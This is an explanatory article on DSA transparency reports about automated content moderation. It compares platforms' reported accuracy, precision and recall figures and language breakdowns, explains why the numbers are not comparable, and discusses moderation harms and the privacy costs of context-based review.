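Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to report how they use automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official EU language. They must also report how many moderators they have for each language and the moderators' linguistic expertise, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

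The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* introduced a common format for data from July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automatic removals and explain how they calculated them. But Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the rules don't define accuracy or require platforms to set a target in advance. A platform could base its figure on a random sample that people recheck, or just on the share of decisions that users didn't successfully appeal. All three work at Meta, which has to file these reports, but anyone can check their reading against the Digital Services Act.

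The duty also covers only official EU languages. A platform doesn't have to publish an accuracy figure for Turkish, Arabic or Russian, although millions of people in the EU speak them.

### What the platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first standard reports from eight social networks, covering the second half of 2025.

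| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
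| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

Only Facebook and Instagram covered every official language. (The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, and says in one place that LinkedIn reported by country.) Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, since Belgium has three official languages and Dutch speakers live in more than one country.

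The percentages probably aren't comparable. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its recall is 52%, which is possible if violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a filter with Facebook's precision and recall makes the correct decision about 99.95% of the time. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set of decisions, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 89%. They may be averages over different groups of content.

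TikTok's report suggests another difference in definitions. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. TikTok gives the same two figures as its recall and precision. If "violating content" means the violations that TikTok found, its recall is the share of them that it handled automatically, and excludes violations that nobody noticed. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for users' content means that its automated systems catch almost nothing, unless that figure also rests on an unusual definition or a mistake.

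In a report for an April-to-September period, X used appeals and successful appeals, by country, to represent its possible error rate. Appeals can't measure missed abuse, and many people never appeal when a platform wrongly removes their posts. A platform could also make its error rate look lower by granting fewer appeals.

Appeals still give a lower limit on the share of removals that were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If the reversals corrected real mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, no matter who chose to appeal. They cite European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. But we can't use the lower limit to rank languages, because it rises when more people appeal, so a language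 whose speakers rarely appeal could have the lowest figure even if it had the most mistakes.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale?* notes that platforms don't have to record the language of the content they moderated. The database's counts also don't match the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content under its own rules, while Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 in the database.

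### Harm from missing and from removing

Moderation failures in poorly served languages have coincided with serious violence. Sabadin and colleagues cite a human rights assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Many people there relied on Facebook for nearly everything they did online. The paper also cites a 2023 Amnesty International report on the war in northern Ethiopia, according to which Meta's moderation failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans while its algorithms spread that content. Neither case shows how much violence a better text filter would have prevented, since staffing, company decisions and recommendation systems also mattered.

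Over-removal harms people too. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Another team found that a classifier rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, partly because it treated friendly mock insults as real ones. Both examples are in English, so plentiful data in a language doesn't protect everyone who speaks it.

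TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* describes account suspensions that cut people off from family and friends, and the removal of vital health information. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its rulings between November 2024 and August 2025. That share isn't an estimate of platforms' error rate, because people choose which cases to bring and the centre ruled for the user by default when a platform didn't send the content.

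### The privacy cost of context

Conversation-level review can catch threats and grooming that are not apparent in single messages, but it exposes far more private speech. In the cost example, the classifier was unsure about 50,000 of the day's million messages. If the service also sent the language model the 20 messages surrounding each one, it could send up to a million extra messages. Some would be duplicates, but many would come from people whose own messages raised no suspicion.

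Human review adds to the intrusion. In an invented example, 100 of a million conversations involve grooming, and a filter catches 90 of them while flagging 1% of the rest. Analysts would receive 10,089 conversations, of which 9,999 are innocent. They would read even more innocent conversations in a language where the filter over-flags more. The errors may be worst outside English, because research on how groomers talk comes almost entirely from English chats.

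A service can limit the exposure by reading context only after a specific warning sign, starting with a few messages and reading more only if those add to the suspicion. It can also delete the copies quickly and restrict who sees them. Each limit has a drawback. For example, a groomer who spends weeks on praise and small talk may give no warning sign until late in the conversation. The intrusion is therefore much easier to justify for contact between children and adults they don't know than for insults between adults, who can block each other or report the message themselves.
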